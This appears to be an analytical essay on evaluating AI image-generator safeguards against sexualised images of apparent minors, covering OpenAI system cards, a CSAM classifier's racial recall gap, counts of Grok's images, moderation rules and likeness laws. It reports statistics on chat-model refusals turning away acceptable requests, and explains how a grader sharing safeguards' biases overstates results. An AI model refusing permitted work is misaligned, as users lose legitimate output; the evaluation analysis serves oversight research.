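The same card reports OpenAI's tests of two versions of its safeguards. The first blocked prompts and finished images that its classifiers flagged. The second also allowed the chat model to refuse a request before image generation began. OpenAI measured how often each version avoided producing an unsafe image and how often it fulfilled an acceptable request.

OpenAI used three sets of tests. The first came from red teaming, in which outside testers tried to provoke unsafe pictures. OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. The second used software-generated conversations, and the third used text prompts meant to reflect real use.

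| Test set | Safe outcomes, basic system | With chat refusals | Acceptable requests served, basic system | With chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External red team | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Automated red team | 96.9% | 97.5% | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 92.9% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

On the external red-team set, chat refusals prevented 16 unsafe outcomes for every 1,000 requests scored on safety, and turned away another 85 of every 1,000 acceptable requests. That is about five unnecessary refusals for each unsafe outcome prevented. The ratio was between eleven and twelve to one on the automated set and about one to one on the real-world set, although rounding makes the last figure very rough. In actual use, the ratio would also depend on the mix of acceptable and unacceptable requests.

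The difference is most likely because red teams work near the edge of the rules, where even an acceptable request can look suspicious. Requests that produce a figure of uncertain age are also near that edge, so the red-team sets are probably a better guide to what is lost through caution in ambiguous cases. The real-world set is probably more useful for estimating how often an ordinary user would notice that loss.

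The real-world set also had the highest rate of unsafe outcomes, at 6.8% even with chat refusals. OpenAI calls this set representative of production, but it drew the examples from across its safety categories, so 6.8% is presumably not the failure rate for all ChatGPT image requests.

All these results combine every policy area. The card's most relevant test covers erotic content separately, but it does not distinguish errors about age from other errors. On 364 examples from human testers, chat refusals raised safe outcomes from 97.1% to 97.9% and lowered acceptable requests served from 91.2% to 88.4%. If all 364 examples counted towards the safety score, the improvement came from about three of them. On 927 automated examples, safe outcomes rose by 0.2 percentage points, while acceptable requests served fell by 1.6. A company might reasonably accept even that trade-off to prevent a mistake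 as serious as a false adult in a sexual image, but it would need to know how many of the prevented outcomes were false adults, which it can't learn from these figures.

### The image cards of 2026

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a different kind of test, in which the company generated 3,112 images from prompts it wrote to produce images that would break its rules. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and the consensus was that 685 broke the rules. OpenAI's check on prompts would have stopped 77.2% of those 685, its check on images 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%, leaving 27 images.

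If the two checks had failed independently, they would have caught 1 − (1 − 0.772) × (1 − 0.873) ≈ 97.1%. The actual figure is only one percentage point lower, so the checks seldom missed the same cases. This is encouraging, but the figure is an average across violence, hate and everything else in the rules. A prompt often shows that someone wants a violent picture, but it may give no sign that the figure will look 16. The image check may therefore have to catch most apparent-age violations by itself.

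The card also shows that recall alone can make a model look much less safe than it is. In "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it produces a picture, the checks caught only 87.5% of the images that broke the rules. But only 6.7% of all images broke the rules in this mode, compared with 22% in standard mode, so the share of safe outcomes was almost the same in thinking mode (99.2%) as in standard mode (99.1%).

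Grading by consensus makes sense for most rules, but it hides ambiguity. If three of ten judgements find that an image breaks the rules because the figure looks like a child, and the other seven find an adult, the image counts as safe. Letting it through doesn't lower the system's recall, because recall is measured only on images graded as violations. Taking ten judgements from one grader also doesn't remove that grader's bias, because it is more like asking one viewer ten times than asking ten viewers.

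In September, OpenAI published the card for Images 2.5, which came in two versions called Sunburst and Flare. The card divides the results into nine policy areas, including sexual content, violence, hate and abuse. It has no row for minors and no measure of how accurately the system judges age. If the system wrongly judged a figure in a sexual image to be an adult, the error would presumably count as a failure under sexual content or abuse, but OpenAI did not report how many prompts in either area tested age.

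For sexual content, unsafe images would have reached the user in 0.52% of tests with Sunburst, 1.04% with Flare and 2.07% with the older Images 2.0. These are exactly the percentages that one, two and four failures in 193 prompts would produce. If that was the size of the test, the 95% confidence interval for Sunburst runs from almost zero to about 2.9%, which includes the older model's result. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe images shown was statistically significant. The card has no row for minors, and even with no failures in 193 such prompts, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 1.5%.

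The 2025 card reported how often the system refused acceptable requests, but neither of these cards does. Without that number, a low rate of unsafe images is hard to interpret, because a system that refused every request would produce no unsafe images. Readers can't tell whether the newer systems judge borderline cases better or refuse more portraits of 20-year-olds.

OpenAI probably has figures on minors, since both cards mention "multiple evaluation stacks" for higher-risk categories involving them, but neither card gives results. Companies have a good reason to withhold test prompts, and perhaps the details of particular failures, because people who want to misuse a generator would look for its weakest point. That reason is weaker for a recall figure for each age band, because anyone can already guess that software makes more mistakes about 17-year-olds than about 7-year-olds. Rodriguez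 and colleagues argue that fear of criticism and legal liability also discourages companies from disclosing errors, and that hiding the risks does not remove them.

### The classifier for abuse material

OpenAI disclosed more about a separate tool, a classifier that estimates whether an image is CSAM, which it released on 16 November 2026 and offered free to approved organisations. The *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (OpenAI, 2026) has sections on the classifier's performance for different groups, its precision in live use and its known limitations. In *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), ROOST, a provider of free online-safety software, calls this the first model card for any CSAM classifier. ROOST offers the classifier through its own review tool and so has a stake in it, though it had been asking for such cards before this one existed.

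The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of CSAM in the United States, helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on restricted data from past cases. This bases the test on actual casework, but it could leave out ambiguous cases, depending on how people had sorted the material. If reviewers exclude the images they can't decide about, like those the doctors in Karabük left undecided, the remaining images are easier to classify than the ones a moderator receives.

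Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. OpenAI also estimated that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. This follows from the first estimate, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% of the flags multiplies precision by 1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive, the new one would find those 200 with 520 flags. Precision would rise from 20% to 38%, and reviewers would have 480 fewer images to check.

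That benefits the people who do this work, but it is weak evidence about recall. Two tools can find equal numbers of abusive images whether both find nearly all of them or both miss the same large share. To find out which is happening, someone has to examine a sample of the images that neither tool flagged.

Results from early users are difficult to compare because each measured something different. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the high-confidence flags were new CSAM, which measures precision only for the clearest cases. The video company invideo AI found that one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on its banning rules as well as on the classifier. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the tool detected 90% of cases involving abusive drawings or animations. This recall figure is the most relevant of the three results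 to synthetic people, since age estimators built for human faces often return nothing for a drawing. However, Newsroom America does not report a corresponding false-alarm rate.

The classifier also has a signal that indicates whether the material may be AI-generated but doesn't address age. This signal could help investigators looking for real victims, though people can disguise a real photograph as a generated one.

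### Where the classifier is weaker

According to ROOST, the card acknowledges weaker performance on images of the youngest children. Age-estimation software hardly ever mistakes a small child for an adult, so the classifier must be missing these images for some other reason, perhaps because it had too few examples to learn from or has trouble recognising the abuse. A CSAM classifier judges both the age of the person and the content of the image, and its recall combines the two. Recall alone therefore doesn't show how well the classifier judges age, including whether it can handle a depicted person who might be 17 or 19.

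The largest disclosed gap is between racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of CSAM images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups reported. It was therefore two and a half to four times as likely to miss an image tagged as showing a Black person (38.7%, against 9.7% to 15.5%). If real cases resemble the test set, the software protects Black children considerably less than children in the other groups.

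An overall figure could easily have hidden this gap. Suppose that 5% of the images in a test are tagged as Black, and that the classifier catches 61.3% of those and 87% of the rest. Its overall recall is 86%, one point lower than if it caught 87% of both groups.

Part of the gap could come from errors about age, since in tests by NIST and by Gaul and colleagues, age estimators mistook minors for adults more often in some groups than in others. A CSAM classifier would miss more images of Black children if it overestimated their ages, but also if its training data contained few such images or if the images were of lower quality. A single recall figure isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Rodriguez and colleagues expect OpenAI to investigate the causes and show improvement. They also point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the tags are a crude way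 to find out which faces the software misjudges.

They rightly praise the company for publishing the gap, because no other developer has published comparable figures. Other classifiers may be fairer, but Rodriguez and colleagues think it reasonable to expect similar biases in them. A platform choosing a product now would be mistaken to prefer another classifier just because its weaknesses are undocumented.

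### A score of zero

Developers not approved for the CSAM classifier may turn to OpenAI's general moderation model, which scores text and images for many kinds of harmful content. One category covers sexual content involving someone under 18, but according to OpenAI's guide to the model, it works only on text, and an image submitted without text receives a score of 0.

A developer who overlooked this could easily read the 0 as strong evidence that a picture shows no child, when the model has not checked for one. The same problem arises when an age estimator finds no face and the platform treats the image as safe. OpenAI separately warns developers that the model is not a substitute for dedicated CSAM detection.

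The meaning of a score can also change, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model and says that rules based on its scores may need recalibration. A developer who chose a cut-off of 0.4 after careful testing could find that the next version scores the same borderline cases at 0.3. OpenAI also advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block, so borderline cases depend on human judgment. For riskier products, it recommends human review of "high-confidence or high-severity signals". A figure of uncertain age will often produce a low-confidence signal, so a developer who followed this advice narrowly might never send it to a reviewer unless the setting made it high-severity.

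### When the developer also marks the answers

Someone has to decide which answers are correct before a company can calculate an error rate. In the 2026 image tests, OpenAI supplied the generator, the safeguards and the grader. If the grader and the safeguards make the same mistakes about apparent age, the published results will overstate how well the safeguards work.

Suppose that 100 test images break the rules because most viewers would see a child. The grader recognises 80 of them and takes the figures in the other 20 for adults. The safeguards block 76 of the 80 but, because they share the grader's bias, none of the 20. The company would honestly report that it blocked 95% of the violating images, when it had blocked 76%. Neither more test images nor more judgements from the same grader would correct this. OpenAI acknowledges in the Images 2.5 card that automated labels may contain errors,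 but the size of the problem depends on whether the grader and the safeguards make the same errors. Finding that out requires a different judge, and for apparent age the obvious choice is human viewers.

A company's test also covers only the requests the company thought of. OpenAI describes its 2026 set as fixed and adversarial, and says the results are not representative of ordinary traffic. A fixed set is useful for comparing two versions of a generator, because both are given the same prompts. It is less useful for predicting failures after release, when millions of people make requests the test didn't include and some change their approach each time the system refuses.

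This subject is harder to test than most because possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries. Developers can't simply collect examples, and outside researchers can't download a company's test set to repeat its work. OpenAI needed NCMEC's restricted data to evaluate its classifier. ROOST says these legal constraints and the difficulty of evaluation have discouraged companies from being the first to publish, and the classifier's card calls for a shared, independent benchmark.

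But the law does not explain why the 2026 image cards have no figures on age. A company can use ordinary portraits to test whether its software recognises a child's face, and these are legal to generate, keep and show to a panel of viewers. OpenAI published a test of this kind for uploaded pictures in 2025.

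## Outside studies of deployed systems and moderators' rules

Researchers outside a company rarely see the requests its system blocks or its classifiers' scores. They can count the images that become public, which come from real users rather than a fixed list of test prompts. But they still have to decide how old each figure looks and how to handle figures whose age they can't judge.

### Counting Grok's images

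In late December 2025, Elon Musk announced that users of his social network, X, could edit any picture posted there with one click, using X's built-in AI system, Grok. The best-known count of the results is *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit. The nonprofit randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January.

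An AI tool classed 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images as photorealistic, sexualised images of people. The definition included people in swimwear, so this figure is not a count of illegal images. The centre then used an AI-assisted process to look for children, and people reviewed images by hand to confirm that the person shown was "clearly under the age of 18", which left 101 images. Each sampled image represents about 231 in the total, which gives the published estimate of 23,338.

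Another random sample would have contained a slightly different number. For a share p found in a sample of n images, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

Here p is 101 / 20,000, or 0.505%, with a margin of 0.098 percentage points. For the total of 4.62 million images implied by the centre's estimate, this gives an interval of about 18,800 to 27,900 images.

That range accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that all 101 images belong in the count and that none of the other sexualised images does. The second assumption is almost certainly false, because the reviewers counted only figures who were "clearly" under 18. A figure whom 60% of viewers see as a minor would count as a child under a majority rule, but a careful reviewer would probably not call that figure clearly under 18. The centre's table labels the 101 images "likely children", which suggests a looser standard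 than the one its reviewers applied.

The unclear cases could easily outnumber the clear ones. The sample held 12,894 other sexualised images. If 1% of them showed someone whom most viewers, though not nearly all, would take for a minor, counting those 129 images would raise the estimate from 23,000 to about 53,000. The 1% is invented, but even one in 650 of the other images would equal the sampling margin of 20 images in either direction. A larger sample would not have reduced this uncertainty.

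The AI-assisted process may also have missed some images of children, so that no reviewer saw them. The centre also took steps to avoid viewing CSAM, which may have kept some of the most serious images from its reviewers. Mistaking adults for children was probably rarer, since few adults look clearly under 18. The 23,000 is therefore best read as a cautious estimate of the obvious cases, and is a poor guide to how many of Grok's figures looked under 18 to most people.

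### What the 95% score measured

The centre reports an F1 score of 95% for its AI tool. F1 is a relative of the F2 score that Gaul and colleagues used, but it gives precision and recall equal weight:

F1 = 2 / (1 / precision + 1 / recall).

The score measures how well the tool found sexualised images of people of any age. Reading it as 95% accuracy in spotting children would be a large mistake, because F1 depends on the base rate. Suppose the tool's precision and recall were both 95%. With about 13,000 true cases in the sample, it would miss 650 of them and wrongly flag 650 of the other 7,000 images, or about 9%. Now suppose a tool with the same recall and false alarm rate were used to find 100 images of children among the 20,000. It would find 95 of them but also flag about 1,850 images that showed no child, and its F1 would be about 9%. The review by hand was therefore very important, and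 an error rate for that review would be more useful than the 95% score.

Estimates differed widely even on the easier question of what counts as sexualised. In its own count, The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised imagery of women. The centre's figure was 65%, or about three million. Some of the gap arises because the centre also counted men and children.

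Neither total separates synthetic people from real ones. The centre did not collect the prompts or original pictures, so it could not tell an edited photograph of a real person from a figure Grok had invented. The count of 101 may combine estimates of real children's ages with impressions of how old invented figures look.

X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January. On 14 January, according to the Scottish political magazine Holyrood, it announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. Because this restriction applies only to real people, it does not by itself cover a synthetic person who looks 16. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images were still publicly accessible on X. The New York Times reported on 22 January that Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations into whether Grok's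 images broke local laws. An investigator who can demand the prompts and the original pictures could separate the real people from the invented ones, which the centre could not do.

### "Complete confidence" that a child is shown

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British nonprofit that finds CSAM online and has it removed, must judge each image rather than estimate a total. Seventeen analysts search for material and respond to reports, and 14 assessors grade images and record the apparent age of each child. Five more people check the work for accuracy and consistency, and they report to a different director to keep them independent of the staff they check.

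When the assessors confirm that an image is criminal, the foundation adds its hash to a list that technology companies use to block copies. Listing an image wrongly judged to show a child could remove a lawful picture from many services at once, so the foundation has good reason for its strict standard. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, its staff assessed more than 600,000 images and videos from the British police database in 2025 and judged a significant proportion non-criminal. In many of these cases, the staff could not determine "with complete confidence" that the material showed a child, or it fell short of the legal threshold in other ways.

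Most of the difficulty lies in judging the ages of older teenagers. In the Internet Watch Foundation's *UK teen's sex abuse imagery identified thanks to IWF analysts' pioneering work* (2025), a senior analyst admits that some of them "slip through" unless someone can supply their age. He describes a girl whose pictures kept appearing on adult sites and who looked to be in her twenties. Analysts began blocking the pictures only when the police database confirmed that she was a child. Analysts routinely seek such confirmation. The Foundation's *Taking Action to Help Older Teens* lists police forces, other hotlines and children who report their own images among the sources that confirm an age.

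None of these sources can help with a synthetic person. A call from the police can make an analyst completely confident that a real person is 17, but an analyst who sees a synthetic figure that looks 17 can be confident only that many viewers would see a child. Applied literally, the foundation's standard would leave most synthetic figures of that apparent age out of its criminal count.

### A category for the doubtful cases

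In October 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation began to grade some images as "exploitative". The category includes images where analysts are highly confident that they are looking at a child but can't be certain without independent confirmation of age. Staff put more than 72,000 images into it in just over two months. That total also includes borderline sexualised pictures and lawful pictures of known victims, so it doesn't show how many images were of unclear age. The category was at first for internal use, but the foundation intends to share it with companies. I think this would be an improvement on a yes or no for both cautious and permissive platforms, since each could decide what to do with the doubtful images.

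For the Internet Watch Foundation's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), analysts collected all 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark web forum in a month and assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal. Twelve analysts spent 87.5 hours on the assessment, or about 28 seconds per image. They judged 2,978 images to be criminal and set aside 390 as "Age in Question" because they could not tell whether the figure was a child or an adult.

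Those 390 undecided images are only 3.5% of the images assessed, but they are at least twice as many as the realistic criminal images that could have shown anyone aged 14 or over. Of the 2,562 criminal images realistic enough to pass as photographs, analysts placed 2,380 in the age bands from 7 to 13, which leaves at most 182. The foundation also thought that users of such a forum had little reason to make figures of ambiguous age, so the undecided share could be higher on ordinary adult sites.

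### Judging realism, and the 2026 figures

Analysts have to judge realism as well as age, because British law treats images that pass as photographs differently from drawings and cartoons. The two kinds go on separate blocking lists. In the 2023 exercise, one analyst found it "odd to question the realness of something that you know isn't real", and others asked colleagues for second opinions on difficult images.

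In 2023, analysts found about six realistic criminal images for every non-photographic one. In 2025 they found 4,586 realistic images and 81 non-photographic ones, a ratio of 57 to one, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Better generators must explain part of the increase, but the 2023 ratio comes from a single forum, and the foundation has generally concentrated its own searches on material that looks photographic.

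In the first half of 2026, the latest period counted, analysts confirmed 6,310 AI-generated still images as CSAM, 40% more than the 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The foundation's earlier total for 2025 was 4,586. The 40% figure understates the increase because it compares six months with twelve. The monthly average rose 2.8-fold, from 376 to 1,052.

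These are counts of what analysts found and could confirm, and they would rise if the foundation searched harder. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) explains that analysts record an image as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this, so the true number may be higher. Analysts therefore count a realistic synthetic image posted without a label as a photograph. If the person shown looks about 17, an analyst might ask the police to confirm their age, although no such person exists.

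### Meta's rule for uncertain ages

Moderators at a social network decide separately whether to remove an image and whether to report it. In March 2022, The New York Times described a leaked training document in which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, told moderators to "err on the side of an adult" when they were unsure of someone's age. Meta's head of safety, Antigone Davis, confirmed the policy, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta's content moderation allegedly misclassifies some cases of child sexual abuse* (2022).

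Meta's reason was the risk of wrongly accusing someone of posting illegal images. The Independent's *Facebook could be letting inappropriate pictures of children through moderation, report alleges* recounts that Davis cited the privacy of people who post sexual images of adults. Some moderators objected. According to Engadget, the distinction matters because Meta reports suspected images of children to NCMEC, which refers them to law enforcement, but may only remove an image of an adult that breaks its rules. PetaPixel's *Two Separate Reports Scrutinize Facebook's Policies and Algorithm* (2022) contrasts the policy with practice at Apple, Snap and TikTok.

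The effect of such a default depends on how often moderators feel unsure. Suppose that their estimates scatter around the true age with a standard deviation of 2.31 years, the figure derived earlier for lay viewers, and that they feel unsure whenever an estimate falls between 16 and 20. The table gives the share of images they would report.

| True age | Doubtful cases treated as adults | Doubtful cases treated as children |
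|---|---|---|
| 14 | 81% | over 99% |
| 17 | 33% | 90% |
| 21 | 2% | 33% |

Under Meta's default, moderators would fail to report two thirds of the 17-year-olds and nearly a fifth of the 14-year-olds, who are well under the limit. The opposite default would lead them to report a third of the 21-year-olds. If sexual images of 21-year-olds were 50 times as common on the platform as those of 17-year-olds, moderators would report about 18 of these adults for every 17-year-old they reported. Meta's worry about false accusations was therefore reasonable, even though its policy would have missed many children.

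The moderators had the better argument where real people are concerned. A report doesn't convict anyone, and the police can sometimes find out how old a person is, as they did for the girl who looked as if she were in her twenties. When an unsure moderator reports an image, it goes to someone who may be able to settle the question, whereas filing it as an adult usually ends the matter. OpenAI's upload classifier had the opposite default from Meta's, but a wrong "child" label there only stopped someone from editing a picture, so both defaults may be defensible for their purposes.

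The argument for reporting is weaker in one respect for synthetic people, because police can't discover the age of someone who doesn't exist. Investigators might still learn that the image was made from a photograph of a real child, or that it is itself a real photograph. Moderators often can't rule out either possibility from the image, so a platform can't safely give them a more relaxed default for people who merely look generated than for real people.

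## When a synthetic person counts as a real one

Investigators can sometimes trace a generated figure to a photograph of a real person, which settles who it shows. More often they have only the picture and someone who thinks they recognize the face. Laws differ on how closely a figure must resemble a real person, and some don't require a matching face.

### Identifiable, similar or merely evoked

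The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images online without the consent of the person shown. It covers "digital forgeries" as well as photographs. A digital forgery must depict an identifiable individual, meaning someone who appears at least partly in the image and whose face, likeness or other distinguishing feature, such as a unique birthmark, is displayed. A reasonable person viewing the image as a whole must also find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual".

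The last three words make this test stricter than the PROTECT Act's, because the image has to pass for a photograph of the complainant, not just of some actual minor. The reasonable person therefore needs to know what the complainant looks like, but the Act that sets this test doesn't specify how well.

An accidental resemblance would be hard to prosecute. The publisher must act knowingly, and if the person is an adult, the publication must cause harm or be intended to cause it. A court might also hold that a person does not "appear" in a picture that only happens to look like them.

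The Act's removal procedure is much easier to use. A complainant sends the platform a signed request that gives the image's location and their contact details, and briefly states that they believe in good faith the image is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image. It is not liable for removing a lawful image in good faith, but the Federal Trade Commission can take action against it for ignoring valid requests. A moderator who can't tell whether the image shows the complainant therefore has a strong incentive to remove it.

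The EU's AI Act uses a looser test, which requires resemblance rather than identifiability and doesn't mention consent or harm. It defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. The consequence is also milder, since people who use AI to make a deep fake generally only have to disclose that it is artificial. A realistic synthetic person who resembles nobody is not a deep fake under this definition, although a picture of that person at an invented riot in a real city could be. *EU-Parlament beschließt Verbot von KI für sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Kammer, 2026) reports that the European Parliament voted in June for a stricter rule on one kind of content, an EU-wide ban on AI for sexualised deepfakes.

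American courts have protected identity even when no face was copied. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), Ford's advertising agency had asked the singer Bette Midler to perform in a commercial. When she declined, it hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. The commercial used neither her name nor her picture, but a federal appeals court held that deliberately imitating a widely known, distinctive voice to sell a product was unlawful.

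The same court went further in *White v. Samsung* (1992). Samsung had advertised its video recorders with a robot in a wig, gown and jewellery, standing beside a letter board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*, the game show that Vanna White co-hosted. The court held that the robot was not White's "likeness" under California's statute, but that a jury could still find that Samsung had appropriated her identity. Together, the costume and letter board left little doubt that the robot was supposed to be White, though each detail meant little by itself. Face-matching software would not have matched the robot to White, because it didn't have her face.

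By contrast, New York's law on "synthetic performers" in advertisements applies when a generated figure gives the impression of a human performer who is "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer", as quoted by the law firm MSK. Advertisers must conspicuously disclose that they have used such a figure. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, according to the summary by the New York State Senate (2025). McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* adds that the duty began on 9 June 2026 and applies only to advertisers who actually know that the figure is synthetic.

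Taken literally, the definition requires proof that the figure is not recognisable as any performer anywhere, which nobody can provide. In practice, an advertiser will presumably disclose unless someone recognises a performer, in which case the dispute becomes about likeness. Resemblance to a private person who has never performed does not affect the duty to disclose. Mon (2026), in *NY “Synthetic Performer” Law Goes into Effect*, lists questions advertisers are still asking, including whether the law covers a synthetic figure who appears only in a background crowd.

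### Two proposals for a general right

These American rules each cover a limited field, such as intimate images or advertising. Denmark and the US Senate are considering broader rights over realistic copies of a person.

Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October 2026 and hopes it will take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The bill would ban sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without that person's consent. Somebody turned a photograph from Stampe's own profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) notes that satire, parody and political criticism would remain lawful unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others. Stampe expects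 courts to find that line difficult to draw.

The *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, an earlier version that Denmark notified to the European Commission, explains the test in more detail. An imitation is "realistic" if people are likely to confuse it with a real depiction of the person. The rule would not cover a painted portrait or a figure with neon green skin, but discreet elven ears might not prevent confusion. Protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. Breaking the rule would not be a crime, but the person imitated could claim compensation.

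The draft is unusually relevant to synthetic people because it doesn't require intent. Someone who published a generated portrait without knowing that it looked like a real Dane could break the rule if a chance resemblance counts as an "imitation", which the draft doesn't settle. The publisher also has to prove consent, but can't ask for it without knowing that the lookalike exists.

The draft's main purpose is to get imitations removed from platforms. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that making imitations illegal in Denmark would give users a legal basis for reporting them under the EU's Digital Services Act. There is disagreement about whether this requires a new right (European Commission IP Helpdesk, *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes*, 2026). The draft was meant to take effect in July 2026, and the October bill is the government's next attempt.

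In the United States, the NO FAKES bill would create a federal right to control digital replicas of one's voice and appearance. Both producers and distributors of unauthorised replicas would be liable (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026), although senators Lee, Cruz and Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns (Cogent Strategies, *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*). *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (LegiScan, 2026) lists that vote as the bill's latest action, so both chambers still need to approve it.

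| Rule | Connection to a real person | Must it look real? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | An identifiable individual appears in it | Yes | Criminal penalties, removal within 48 hours |
| EU AI Act | It resembles an existing person | Yes | Disclosure |
| *Midler* and *White* | It evokes a known identity | No | Damages |
| New York advertising law | No performer is recognisable | It must suggest a human performer | Disclosure |
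| Danish draft | People are likely to confuse it with the person | Yes | Removal, compensation |
| NO FAKES bill | It replicates a person's voice or appearance | Yes, in the 2025 version | Liability for makers and distributors |

Lawmakers also disagree about whether a label saying "AI-generated" should excuse an image. Under the Danish draft, a clear label makes confusion less likely and can take an image outside the rule. The DEFIANCE Act is a US bill that would let victims of intimate forgeries sue, and under the version the Senate passed, an image can be a forgery regardless of any label or disclosure. The difference makes sense, because a label can correct a false belief about what a politician said but does little for someone whose classmates are sharing a humiliating picture they already know is fake.

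### How well people match strangers' faces

All these tests except New York's depend on somebody connecting the figure to a particular person, and people do this far better with faces they know. In an experiment reported in *Variability in photos of the same face* (2011), Rob Jenkins and colleagues asked British viewers to sort 40 photographs of two Dutch celebrities by person. The viewers did not know how many people were pictured, and the median number of piles they made was between seven and eight. Dutch viewers, who knew the celebrities, nearly always made two.

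Moderators and jurors will usually be in the position of the British viewers. Training may not help them much. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, a 2014 paper by David White and colleagues, found that Australian passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them. The officers did no better than students on a related test.

Children's faces are even harder to compare. In *The performance of practitioners conducting facial comparisons on images of children*, Michalski, Heyer and Semmler (2019) tested 120 government employees who compare faces for a living. Each employee judged whether 198 pairs of official photographs showed the same child or two different children. Half the pairs showed the same child, and the photographs in a pair were taken up to ten years apart.

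The practitioners were right 81.8% of the time. They correctly judged 87.0% of the pairs that showed the same child but only 76.7% of those that showed different children. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, practitioners scored 74% on children and 92% on adults.

The 23% error rate comes from a test in which the pairs of different children were lookalikes, so it doesn't apply to two children picked at random. To find each of these pairs, the researchers used face-recognition software to search several million photographs for the most similar faces, then chose the closest one of suitable quality and broadly similar appearance. This makes the result more useful here, because a reviewer checking face-search results also sees lookalikes.

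Results also depended on the child's age and the gap between the photographs. Accuracy was generally lowest when a pair included an infant. For pairs of different children, it also dropped noticeably when the gap exceeded seven years, and in the worst combination of age and gap it was 45%, slightly below chance. A moderator who compares a generated figure with an old school photograph therefore has particularly weak grounds for deciding that they show the same child.

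Errors are harder to define when one of the faces is synthetic. If the generator copied nobody, "different" is always the right answer to Michalski and colleagues' question. But the Danish draft is about confusion. If a quarter of careful viewers mistake a synthetic person for a real one, their answers are evidence that the picture is confusing, just as viewers' guesses about a synthetic person's age are evidence of its apparent age.

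### How software sets the bar

Face-recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers, as an age estimator does, but its developers train it to produce similar lists for different pictures of the same person. It then compares two lists and returns a similarity score, which is not the probability that the pictures show one person. To interpret the score, developers run the software on a very large number of pairs known to show different people and choose a threshold that only a small share of them exceed. This share, called the false match rate, is often set at one in a million.

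That sounds strict enough for almost any purpose, and for comparing two pictures it is. But anyone who wants to know whether a generated face resembles *somebody* has to compare it with a whole gallery of real faces. If the gallery holds N people, none of whom the figure depicts, and the false match rate is f, then

expected false matches = N × f,

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

The next table uses a false match rate of one in a million throughout.

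| People in the gallery | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 100 million | 100 | practically certain |

Every row uses the same software and portrait. With a large enough gallery, every synthetic person "matches" somebody, so a match by itself is very weak evidence that the generator depicted that person.

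Human review would remove many of the false matches, but not enough. Suppose the figure does depict one of the 100 million people, and the software returns that person along with 100 lookalikes. If reviewers performed as well as the practitioners did with children's faces, they would confirm the right person 87% of the time, but they would also confirm about 23 of the lookalikes, so only about one in 28 confirmed matches would be correct.

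The operator could raise the threshold instead. If the scores for pictures of different people follow a bell curve, a false match rate of one in a million puts the threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average, and a rate of one in a billion puts it at 6.0. The stricter threshold reduces the expected false matches in the gallery of 100 million from 100 to 0.1. But if the scores for two pictures of the same person centre on 6.5 standard deviations above that average, with the same spread, the software misses 31% of genuine matches instead of 4%. The missed matches would include real people whose likeness somebody had deliberately copied.

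A single false match rate also hides differences between groups. In its 2019 face recognition report, *Demographic Effects*, NIST found that false match rates could differ between groups by a factor of ten, sometimes more than a hundred, and were higher for children. At ten times the assumed rate, a gallery of a million people would produce ten false matches instead of one. The rates also come from pairs of real people, and may differ when one face is generated.

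### When the resemblance is not chance

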